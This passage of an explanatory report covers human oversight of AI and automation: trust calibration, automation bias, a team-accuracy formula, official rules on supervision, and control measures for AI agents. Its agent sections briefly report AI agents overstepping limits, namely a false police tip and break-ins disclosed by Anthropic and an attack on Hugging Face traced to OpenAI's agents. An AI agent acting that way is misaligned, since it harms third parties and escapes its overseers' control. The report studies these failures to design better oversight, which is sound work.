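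The robot example comes from a 2001 thesis by Terrence Fong, who met the requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. In the benefits office, a screen that only let caseworkers accept or reject the final recommendation would fail the directability requirement. If the system misread a payslip and recommended refusing a claim, caseworkers could reject the recommendation, but they could not correct the figure and get a new one.

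Johnson and colleagues used their method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. The team recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its own grasp and the script did not let the operator check it either.

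The team then let the operator step through the script and preview each action, but any failure still meant abandoning the script and recording a new one. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. Over five competition runs, the team used 50 scripts, and half of them ran without intervention. The operator paused a script to check it about nine times per run and corrected about seven actions. Eight scripts failed, but the team recovered every time.

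The team won with a score of 52, and the runner-up scored 39. This is weak evidence for the method, because the teams also differed in their software and operators. The history of the script is better evidence, because the same team tried similar automation with and without a way for the operator to step in. But the team did not count the early failures, and it was judging its own method.

### Smith's framework and the National Academies report

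Coactive design works at the level of single tasks. Carol Smith, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which the US Defense Department funds, published a broader framework in 2019 for teams that build AI for government. Smith (2022), in *Engaging with Ethics to Make Trustworthy Experiences*, presents its four themes:

- Accountable to humans: people keep ultimate control, and they are responsible for final decisions that affect someone's life, quality of life, health or reputation.
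- Cognizant of speculative risks and benefits: the team imagines harmful as well as good uses, and plans who can report misuse, to whom, and whether to turn the system off.
- Respectful and secure: the system protects privacy and data rights, and is robust and reliable.
- Honest and usable: the system identifies itself as AI, and its makers are open about its known biases and other problems.

Under the first theme, designers must ensure that every significant decision the system makes can be explained, overridden, appealed and reversed. They must also define which responsibilities belong to the system and which to people. Smith illustrates this with an imaginary delivery-tracking app. The team has to decide whether the app or the customer adds new shops and chooses when to send an alert.

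Smith pairs the framework with a checklist meant to start such conversations. It is useful for that, but an office could tick most of the boxes without supervising anything. The invented office could claim that decisions can be overridden at both level 5 and level 6, although a fifth of them would go out unread at level 6. "Reversible" also needs care, because an appeal can restore a wrongly refused benefit but may come too late for a claimant who has already lost her home.

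The National Academies committee wrote its report for the US Air Force's research laboratory, and much of its advice is more demanding. It thinks a human-AI team will outperform people or AI alone only if the people can understand and predict the system's behaviour, trust it to an appropriate degree, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time.

Designers should study the place where people will use an AI system. The National Academies report describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The problems came from conditions at the clinics, and researchers discovered them only by going there. The committee also wants designers to test the whole team of people and machines in situations at or beyond the limits of the AI system's competence, because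 people may have to take over unexpectedly when it fails.

The committee also says that after a system is released, an organisation should check it for drift, audit its data and models, and keep a record where users can report strange or wrong behaviour. The organisation should also work out in advance which other work would suffer if the system failed. In the benefits office, for example, the payments team may be unable to process claims without the system's summaries.

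The committee acknowledges that little of this rests on proof. It found descriptions of what matters in human-AI teams, but no computational models and no measurements of how much each factor matters. A designer with a fixed budget therefore could not calculate whether to spend it on clearer explanations or on more time per case. The committee also found little research on how to design teams that cope well at the limits of an AI system's abilities, and it called for researchers to develop and test new methods. It often labels its advice as its own judgment, so a government should treat the report as informed opinion on these points.

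### Tool or teammate

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that designers should not describe AI systems as teammates. He doubted that the systems could do what the word implies and worried that users would feel misled and disappointed. He preferred terms such as "supertools", "tele-bots" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves people's goals and people stay in control.

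The National Academies committee, chaired by the engineer Mica Endsley, replied that his arguments had merit but that the word "team" was still worth keeping. It agreed that AI systems at the time fell well short of good teammates, but thought the word gave designers a goal. A map helps a soldier perform better, but it does not adapt when her plans change or back her up when she makes a mistake. An AI system might do both, and designers who think of it only as a tool may not plan for the coordination this takes. The committee also rejected the idea that members of a team must have equal authority or responsibility.

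This argument defends the word "teammate" as a guide for engineers, but Shneiderman was mainly concerned with users. A definition in a report has little influence on a caseworker whose manager introduces new software as a colleague. Researchers have defined a measure of how far people see a machine as a teammate, which includes whether they perceive it as altruistic and benevolent. People may perceive these qualities in software that lacks them, so a high score is not evidence that the description is accurate.

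Responsibility is the more serious problem. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) points out that current legal and ethical frameworks assume human intent, which leaves a "responsibility gap" when an AI system causes harm. If an official and an AI system refuse a valid claim, calling them a team suggests that they share the blame, but only the official can answer for it. Yet blaming the official for everything would be unfair if the evidence of the mistake wasn't visible on their screen. A fairer rule would hold officials responsible for what they could observe and change, and managers responsible for the rest.

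A reader can distrust the word "team" and still accept the design principles. The committee lists a 2005 paper by Klein, Feltovich and Woods among those making points similar to Shneiderman's, yet Feltovich also co-wrote *Coactive Design*, which aims to make robots better teammates. Engineers can use "team" as a reminder that each party's work depends on the other's. Lawmakers and managers would do better to write "system" and name the official accountable for each decision.

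### Agents that work for hours

These frameworks are harder to apply to agents than to a system that makes one recommendation at a time. For example, the benefits office might replace its system with an agent that also writes to employers, updates records and schedules payments.

At level 5, an agent that took one action every ten seconds would need 1,440 approvals in four hours. A caseworker who spent 30 seconds checking each one would need 12 hours. Approving every action is therefore impractical, and people asked to do it would probably stop reading what they approve.

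The levels are still useful if the office assigns one to each kind of action rather than to the agent as a whole. The agent could look up records that the office already holds and report doing so only if asked (level 8). It could write to an employer only after a caseworker approved the message (level 5), because the office cannot take back a letter that reveals a person's claim. It could recommend refusing a claim but not refuse one itself (level 4). This combines the ten levels with Smith's test of whether a decision is reversible.

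Keeping an AI system predictable for the people who work with it is harder. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, describes effective teams as ones that share an understanding of how the system works and what each member is good at. A caseworker can build that understanding over months, but it may be out of date as soon as the developer updates the model.

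Fong's robot asked for help when it was unsure about an obstacle. The false police tip and the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 suggest that an agent may not recognise when it should ask. An office should therefore use software outside the model to block certain actions until a person approves them, rather than rely on the agent to decide when it needs permission.

Handover, when a person takes over from the machine, also becomes harder. SRI's *Designing better human-machine teams* describes a research institute's project to apply coactive design to complex teams that have to respond in real time. Its researchers criticise designs that only detect a failure and assume that someone will be available to help. In the robot competition, the operator was already watching when a script failed, but an agent's supervisor may have been doing other work for three hours. The supervisor first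 has to find out what the agent has done, what it has left unfinished and what can still be undone.

Carnegie Mellon University describes a framework for human-AI teams that treats reasoning, memory and attention as processes that people and AI systems can share. During a long run, the agent holds most of the memory of the task, while the supervisor is paying attention to other things. The office could have the agent write a short summary at fixed points, with links to a log that the agent cannot edit, because the summary may be wrong.

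A person who takes over also needs a way to do the work without the automation. The robot team gave almost all of its arm commands through a convenient visual control. It gave only 1% through a slower method that moved each joint separately, but it would have failed three of its five hose runs without that method. Similarly, a caseworker in the benefits office needs to be able to decide a claim from the original documents. Deciding the monthly sample of claims again would help staff keep that skill.

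None of this helps if nobody knows that a handover is needed. OpenAI did not trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until a week after the attack ended. Agents that can do damage quickly need an alarm that doesn't depend on a supervisor happening to look at the log.

The office also has to decide what the agent does if the supervisor does not respond. When Fong's operator failed to answer in time, the robot made its own decision, which is reasonable for a robot that would otherwise stay stopped in front of a rock. An agent that is about to stop someone's benefit should instead leave the claim unchanged and move on to other work.

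## Trust, over-reliance and team performance

The design of a human-machine team determines what people can check, but how much they do check depends partly on how much they trust the machine. They miss its errors when they trust it too much and reject correct answers when they trust it too little.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude. A person who trusts a machine expects it to help achieve their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a recommendation or leaving an autopilot switched on.

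Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022), a paper on who is legally responsible for such teams, defines it as the demonstrable likelihood that a system behaves as designed. This definition is too narrow for a government, because software can behave as designed and still apply a benefit rule wrongly if its designer misunderstood the rule. IDA, a non-profit organisation that advises the US Defense Department, asks for explicit evidence that a system is likely enough to do what it should and avoid what it shouldn't. That evidence should take into account how the system interacts with people.

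People can rely on a machine without trusting it. A caseworker with 60 files to finish by the evening may confirm recommendations she doubts. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to engage it. Lee and See therefore treat trust as one influence on reliance, alongside others such as workload and people's confidence in their own ability. Staff who say in a survey that they are sceptical of an AI system may still not be checking its work.

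### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. Both can cause problems. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not notice that their automated navigation had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation.

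A person's trust in an AI system can match its average accuracy and still be of little use in deciding which recommendations to check. Suppose the AI system in the invented benefits office is right on 97% of claims with typed documents and 69% of claims with handwritten ones. If three quarters of claims are typed, it is right 90% of the time overall. A caseworker who trusts every recommendation at 90% matches that average, but she will check the typed claims too much and the handwritten ones too little. Lee and See would say that her trust has poor resolution, because it changes little even when the system's ability varies a lot.

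Trust should also be specific to each function. The system may read documents well but apply the rules on self-employment badly, and a caseworker who thinks of it as "good" overall will miss those errors. Caseworkers also need to reassess their trust when the system is updated.

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in a system on its performance, how it works and the purpose it was built for. People use feelings and reputation as well as reasoning, so a colleague's enthusiasm may influence them more than a test report. The National Academies report on human-AI teaming cautions that trust in technology may differ from trust in people.

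How much people rely on a system in turn affects what they learn about it. An operator who switches a system off gets no further evidence of how well it works, so distrust can outlast the fault that caused it. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) revisit the subject for more capable automation and put more weight on how well a system responds to the person and the situation.

### Measuring trust and reliance

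The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. *Trust in CINTEL*, a project page from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a validated three-item questionnaire. It is short enough to repeat during a shift, which matters if trust changes after an error. Konaev and colleagues also list measures of brain activity and facial expression.

Answers to questionnaires depend heavily on what researchers ask. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States. Yet an earlier study of negative attitudes towards robots found that American participants had the most positive views.

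Behaviour is better evidence of reliance than self-reports, but researchers need to know the right answer in each case. They can then measure over-reliance as the share of the machine's wrong answers that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that people reject. An experiment needs both right and wrong answers from the machine, because if the machine is always right, a participant who accepts every answer without checking gets a perfect score.

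An agent or robot that works continuously may not offer separate answers to accept or reject. The University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams* describes overtrust as leading to excessive "neglect time", the time a machine runs without human intervention. Undertrust leads operators to watch the machine so closely that their other work suffers. Neither neglect time nor monitoring time means much by itself, because ten minutes without supervision might be safe for one agent and unsafe for another.

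### When the team does worse than the machine

In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a claim, a person who rejects a wrong recommendation automatically gets the right answer. The accuracy of the team is then

team accuracy = a·s + (1 − a)·c

where a is the machine's accuracy, s is the share of its correct answers that people accept, and c is the share of its errors that they correct.

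Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time, and caseworkers accept 95% of its correct recommendations and correct 30% of its errors. The team's accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30, or 88.5%. The caseworkers correct 3 errors in every 100 claims but introduce 4.5 new ones, so the office would make fewer mistakes if nobody reviewed the recommendations.

To find the break-even point, set the team's accuracy equal to a and solve for c:

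c = a(1 − s) / (1 − a)

With these figures, the caseworkers would have to correct 45% of the system's errors just to match its accuracy.

Improving on a machine's recommendations gets harder as the machine becomes more accurate, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to wrongly reject. If caseworkers wrongly reject 5% of correct recommendations, they cannot improve on a machine that is more than about 95.2% accurate, even if they correct every error. With a machine that is 98% accurate, people who correct 30% of its errors still lower overall accuracy unless they wrongly reject fewer than about 0.6% of its correct answers.

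The formula also explains why an office should not judge supervision by how often staff override the system. Three groups of caseworkers could each override 7.5% of the recommendations from a system that is 90% accurate, with very different results:

| How they override | Correct answers accepted (s) | Errors corrected (c) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when the system is wrong | 100% | 75% | 97.5% |
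| As in the example above | 95% | 30% | 88.5% |
| At random | 92.5% | 7.5% | 84% |

The formula counts all errors equally. An office that considers a wrongful refusal much worse than a wrongful approval might sensibly accept lower overall accuracy in return for fewer wrongful refusals. The formula also treats s and c as fixed, although people may look less carefully once errors become rare.

### What the experiments show

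Experiments suggest that human-AI teams often perform worse than the person or the AI, whichever is better, would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, compared human-AI combinations with this baseline. The comparison is demanding because a combination can do much better than unaided people and still count as a failure if the AI alone does better.

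The review covered 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The effect size was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which means their average result was 0.23 standard deviations lower. The standard deviation measures how widely results vary.

The effect varied by kind of task. It was −0.27 for decisions, such as classifying an image or forecasting demand, and +0.19 for creating content. But the confidence interval for creating content included zero, and few of the experiments tested it. The evidence that the two kinds of task differ is therefore stronger than the evidence that people and AI reliably create better work together.

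MIT Sloan notes that combinations of people and AI were most likely to succeed in tasks where people outperform AI when each works alone. This may be because people who are good at a task can recognise when the machine's answer is wrong. When the machine is better, its users may be unable to reliably spot its few errors.

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the systems studied predate the wide use of chatbots. Two experiments from 2025 tested newer language models, and neither found that the human-AI team beat the AI alone.

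Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Users often gave the model incomplete information or did not take up a correct suggestion, so over-reliance cannot explain this result. Testing the model alone was a poor guide to how much it would help them.

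*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 70 clinicians to work on diagnostic cases with either conventional resources or a specially designed chatbot. Clinicians with conventional resources scored 75% on average. Those with the chatbot scored 82% when they gave the first opinion and 85% when the chatbot did. The chatbot alone scored 90%. Using the chatbot gave doctors a large gain, but they did not outperform the chatbot alone, which is consistent with the earlier review.

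Both experiments used written cases, and developers have since released much more capable models. Better models should improve team performance, but the break-even formula implies that people will find it harder to improve yes-or-no decisions. An office may still have reason to keep people involved, because they can answer to a claimant and notice that a rule is unfair, which accuracy scores don't measure.

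### Automation bias

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the machine did not alert them to it. In an error of commission, they follow a machine's incorrect advice.

Konaev and colleagues describe a flight simulator study that tested whether 25 pilots would miss automation failures and act on false warnings. The pilots missed 55% of the failures, such as a wrongly loaded altitude. When an automated warning falsely reported an engine fire, every pilot shut the engine down, although its other readings were normal. The missed failures are stronger evidence of a general problem, because the engine result rests on a single event and a pilot might reasonably prefer losing a healthy engine to ignoring a real fire.

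The more experienced pilots were less likely to detect failures, but experience had the opposite effect in a study of radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 scans in the main test.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall |
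|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% | 71% |

The overall figures follow from the formula for team accuracy, with a = 0.70. Only the very experienced radiologists did better than the suggestions, and only slightly. Skill at the underlying task probably helps people catch a machine's errors, while long use of a reliable machine may make them complacent. A manager who assigns experienced staff to supervise an AI system should consider whether their experience is in the task or in using the machine.

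### The Patriot shooting of April 2003

On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot. According to Konaev and colleagues, the highly automated Patriot system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, and the tactical director ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, this was in effect an order to fire, and the system fired a few seconds later.

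Investigators partly blamed the operators' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Konaev and colleagues give several reasons for that trust. The operators were fairly junior, and the culture of Army air defence encouraged faith in the technology. Their training had given them too little practice in telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. The threat of Iraqi chemical attacks also pressured them to act fast.

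Most of these causes lay outside the control room. Telling the operators to be more sceptical would not have changed the automatic mode, and they had only seconds to question the system's output. A Patriot battery had already shot down a British Tornado, so the Army also had a warning that the system could mistake friendly aircraft for missiles.

### Remedies

**Explanations.** Showing people why a machine reached its answer can make over-reliance worse. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on judging the tone of reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test, tasks chosen because people and the AI were about equally accurate at them. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so in the formula's terms, s rose but c fell.

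A machine's reliability may affect people's trust in it more than information about its reasoning does. Konaev and colleagues report on a simulated robot that carried equipment for a squad of soldiers. People trusted the robot less when it made errors, and displaying information about its reasoning did not reduce this loss of trust. However, trusting a robot less may be the right response when it makes errors.

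**Confidence displays.** A machine that shows how sure it is can help people decide which answers to check, but the evidence is mixed. In a study of the robot, showing information about uncertainty did not increase trust, while other research that Konaev and colleagues cite found that uncertainty estimates improved the team's performance. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores improved trust calibration but not the accuracy of decisions. They suggest that people also need knowledge that the machine lacks. For example, telling a caseworker that the system is unsure about a payslip helps little if she cannot read the payslip either.

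**Deciding first.** People who commit to an answer before seeing the machine's have to think about the case. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 participants, along with two other designs that slowed people down by making them wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so staff may look for ways around them.

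Deciding before seeing the AI's opinion does not always improve the result. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who gave their opinion before seeing the chatbot's scored 82%, while those who saw the chatbot's opinion first scored 85%, though the difference may be due to chance. The method also takes a lot of staff time. If deciding a claim without help takes 45 minutes, doing so for all 10,000 claims would take the benefits office's staff 7,500 hours a month, the full-time work of nearly 50 caseworkers. The office could reserve the method for handwritten documents and proposed refusals.

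**Training.** Konaev and colleagues found evidence that training can make people less complacent by showing them how often a system fails, but also that familiarity can lead them to rely on it too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Doctors whose chatbot advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no such errors. The doctors still showed automation bias after training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it did not test whether training reduced the bias.

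Any safeguard can change how people behave. According to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, studies found that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front. A caseworker who knows a colleague will check her decisions may take less care over them, so the second review may add less protection than the office expects.

None of these remedies works well enough for an office to adopt it without testing. An office could try one with some of its staff and compare their s and c with those of the remaining staff. A remedy that only makes people reject more recommendations would raise c but lower s.

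### Loss of skill

Even a well-calibrated team can deteriorate if people lose the ability to do the work themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after.

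The study compared 1,443 patients, but it was not a randomised trial, and the patients and the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. The result is a serious warning, but it does not prove that AI caused the decline. All the doctors had long experience, so trainees who have never worked without AI might be affected differently.

Loss of skill is hard to spot while the machine works well. If caseworkers gradually became worse at reading payslips, the benefits office's accuracy would change little as long as the system read them well. The office would discover the problem when the system failed and c turned out to be much lower than at the last check. Having staff decide a sample of claims again without the system would reveal the decline earlier and give them practice.

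### Two frameworks for managing trust

In *Trusted Partners*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Konaev and colleagues recommend more research on trust itself. They argue that the US military has concentrated on making systems more reliable and transparent, which is necessary but does not ensure that people rely on them appropriately. They want experiments in realistic operating conditions, research with allied countries, and studies of how workload, uncertainty, explanations and reliability affect trust.

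The paper's main evidence for a gap in research on trust comes from US military research budgets for 2020. Only 18 of the 789 research components on autonomy and 11 of the 287 on AI mentioned "trust". This is a crude measure, as the paper acknowledges, because many other projects studied related subjects such as transparency.

The case for studying workload is stronger. Konaev and colleagues cite an estimate that having unmanned trucks follow a crewed one in a supply convoy would put 37% fewer soldiers at risk. But each remaining soldier would have more to watch and decide, and people make more automation bias errors when they are busy. A trial that counted only the soldiers removed from danger would miss the added risk that the others make mistakes. But CSET's recommendations are mostly for researchers and give a commander little help in deciding whether a particular team is safe today.

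*A risk-based trust framework for assuring the humans in human-machine teaming* (2024), by Zena Assaad of the Australian National University, treats a mismatch between people's trust in a system and the system's abilities as a safety risk, to be assessed like other risks. It focuses on measures for the people in the team when an organisation puts a system into use. Assaad argues that assuring the machine alone is not enough, because people contribute at least as much as machines to whether a team is trustworthy.

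The research on automation bias supports that argument, but not any particular way of scoring the risk. Researchers would have to compare teams that used the framework with teams that did not to show that it works. Such a framework is needed. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a research outline from the US Naval Postgraduate School, says current methods of safety assurance, including the US military's standard one, are not adequate for teams with advanced autonomous systems.

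The benefits office could use the formula for such an assessment. If the system is 90% accurate, it makes 1,000 wrong recommendations a month. Caseworkers who correct 30% of these let 700 through. If they also reject 5% of the 9,000 correct recommendations, they add 450 wrong decisions. Over-reliance is then the larger problem, and raising c from 30% to 45% without lowering s would prevent 150 wrong decisions a month.

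An organisation can also reduce how much trust a team needs by limiting what an agent may do without approval. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* recommends setting such a limit, called "authorised power", for every part of a system. The limit does not stop a person from accepting a bad recommendation that the agent has correctly referred to them.

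## Official rules for supervising AI systems

Official rules usually require that a person be able to understand an AI system and step in. They seldom set a standard for how many of its errors that person must catch. Four texts show how much the rules differ:

- **Article 14 of the EU's AI Act** covers high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026.
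- **M-25-21**, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers US federal agencies' own use of AI outside national security systems.
- **Directive 3000.09**, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not cyber weapons or mines.
- **JSP 936**, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers AI across British defence, from target recognition to personnel software.

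| | Article 14 | M-25-21 | Directive 3000.09 | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises | People the deployer assigns | Trained operators, and an official who accepts the risk | Commanders and operators | People identified for each context of use, under a senior officer |
| What they must be able to do | Understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop the system | Interpret the output, act on it and manage its risks | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Keep meaningful human control |
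| When | While the system is in use | During use and, where appropriate, on appeal | Before launch; during an attack only for some weapons | Throughout the system's life |
| Training | Enough for the task | Periodic and specific to the system | Certified by the armed service | Suited to the role, including unusual situations |
| How compliance is shown | The provider's documentation and conformity assessment | A signed impact assessment; public summaries of waivers | Tests and two senior reviews | Approvals by level of risk; a yearly assurance statement |

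### The civilian rules

Article 14 has the most detailed list of what a supervisor needs. The provider has to supply the system in such a way that the supervisor can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output in any particular case
- bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

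These are mostly duties to design the system well. Article 14 requires the provider to make an override possible, but it does not require anyone to use it when the system is wrong. The item on automation bias is especially weak, because people who know about this bias can still accept wrong answers, as the trained doctors in Pakistan did. Article 26 also requires deployers to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

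Article 14 of the EU AI Act prescribes a checking procedure only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

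The article leaves a lot open to interpretation. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline*, published on a Spanish government site, covers it in more than 30 pages. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) argues that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective", or when a supervisor understands a system well enough.

M-25-21 applies its safeguards to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the safeguards or stop using the AI. They must test each high-impact system, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. They must also provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", but the memorandum does not define "suitable".

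The memorandum is stronger on accountability. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to the budget office, and the agency normally has to publish a summary. But the memorandum gives the public no rights, so a claimant who was wrongly refused would have to rely on other law.

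### The military rules

Directive 3000.09 requires most of its checks before a weapon enters use. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or request instructions.

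Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from this review. So are supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against fast or massed attacks, provided they target equipment, not people. This exemption probably covers Patriot batteries. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

JSP 936 covers supervision throughout a system's life. It implements the five principles in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), one of which is human responsibility. A project team must state where people are involved and who is responsible in each context of use, and must review this if the context changes. It must also show that the division of work between people and machines leaves no "accountability gap". Training should include situations that strain the team and force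 people to switch to other ways of working.

Each major part of British defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send a yearly statement of ethical assurance to one of the Ministry of Defence's most senior officials. Riskier projects need approval at a higher level, sometimes from ministers. Outsiders can check little of this, although the ministry published *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report by these officers.

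The cover note to JSP 936 describes much of it as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. A team that cannot yet comply is expected to understand the risk and plan how to comply. This is realistic, but it makes it harder to tell a team working towards compliance from one putting it off.

### Human judgment and human control

In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners want a rule requiring "meaningful human control". The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls a centrepiece of the American position.

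A commander can exercise judgment before launching a weapon, whereas control suggests that somebody can still influence the weapon afterwards. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any tank of a certain model inside a ten-kilometre square during the next two hours. If enemy jamming then cuts the radio link, the commander may have exercised judgment in launching the drone but can no longer influence it.

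The American directive would treat the drone as autonomous, because the commander chose a type of tank rather than a particular group of tanks. Senior officials could still approve it, since the commander had judged the target, the area and the time. The drone would not meet a strict reading of "meaningful human control", because nobody could call off the attack if a bus full of refugees stopped beside a tank.

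British policy is closer to the American position than its wording suggests. JSP 936 requires meaningful human control, but lets people exercise it through "context-appropriate human involvement". It lists limits on place, time and function among the ways to constrain a system, and does not name any kind of system as unacceptable. The policy might therefore permit the jammed drone.

States disagree about the terms partly because a treaty could turn either one into a test of which weapons are legal. A duty to keep control throughout an attack might rule out weapons that work when communications are jammed, and missile defences that react faster than people can. The United States has argued that a weapon should carry out its commander's intentions, and that manual control is not always the best way to ensure it does. Supporters of control can reply that a commander cannot foresee everything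 that will happen in two hours, so the judgment made at launch may no longer fit the situation.

Neither "appropriate" nor "meaningful" is precise. Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association criticised the Pentagon for leaving "appropriate levels of human judgment" unexplained when it revised the directive. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that even "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition. Vague terms help diplomats because governments can sign the same statement while planning to buy different weapons, but they don't give engineers a specification to build to.

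On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, so a new version may already have replaced parts of the 2023 text. The order's aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

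### Supervising agents

An office that uses an AI agent has a milder version of the drone problem. Nobody can approve every step, so people have to set limits beforehand and decide which steps are worth interrupting.

Two voluntary documents from 2026 cover how organisations should supervise AI agents. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January, recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks before using it, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. In May, cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia and other allied countries issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks and avoid giving agents broad access.

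**Permission limits** restrict which data and tools an agent can use, and how much it can do with them. They work even when nobody is watching. They also limit the damage if an attacker takes over the agent, which is a major concern of the May guidance. A limit on speed puts a ceiling on mistakes:

most claims affected before a check = claims the agent may change per hour × hours between checks

If the agent in the invented benefits office is limited to changing 20 claims an hour and a caseworker checks its work every two hours, an error can affect at most 40 claims before anyone has a chance to notice it. Without the limit, an error could affect 720 claims if the agent changed one every ten seconds.

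Requiring **approval only for selected actions** saves people's attention for the steps that matter most. Singapore's framework suggests requiring it for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. If 2% of actions needed approval, an agent that takes 1,440 actions in four hours would make about 29 requests. A caseworker could review them all in under two and a half hours, spending five minutes on each. The framework also warns about automation bias and recommends that organisations regularly check that human oversight works.

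**Activity records** let people find and undo mistakes. Each agent needs its own account. If an agent uses a caseworker's login to change a claim, the log will list the change under the caseworker's name, and an investigator may blame the caseworker. Records do not prevent harm, so they are a poor safeguard for actions that nobody can reverse.

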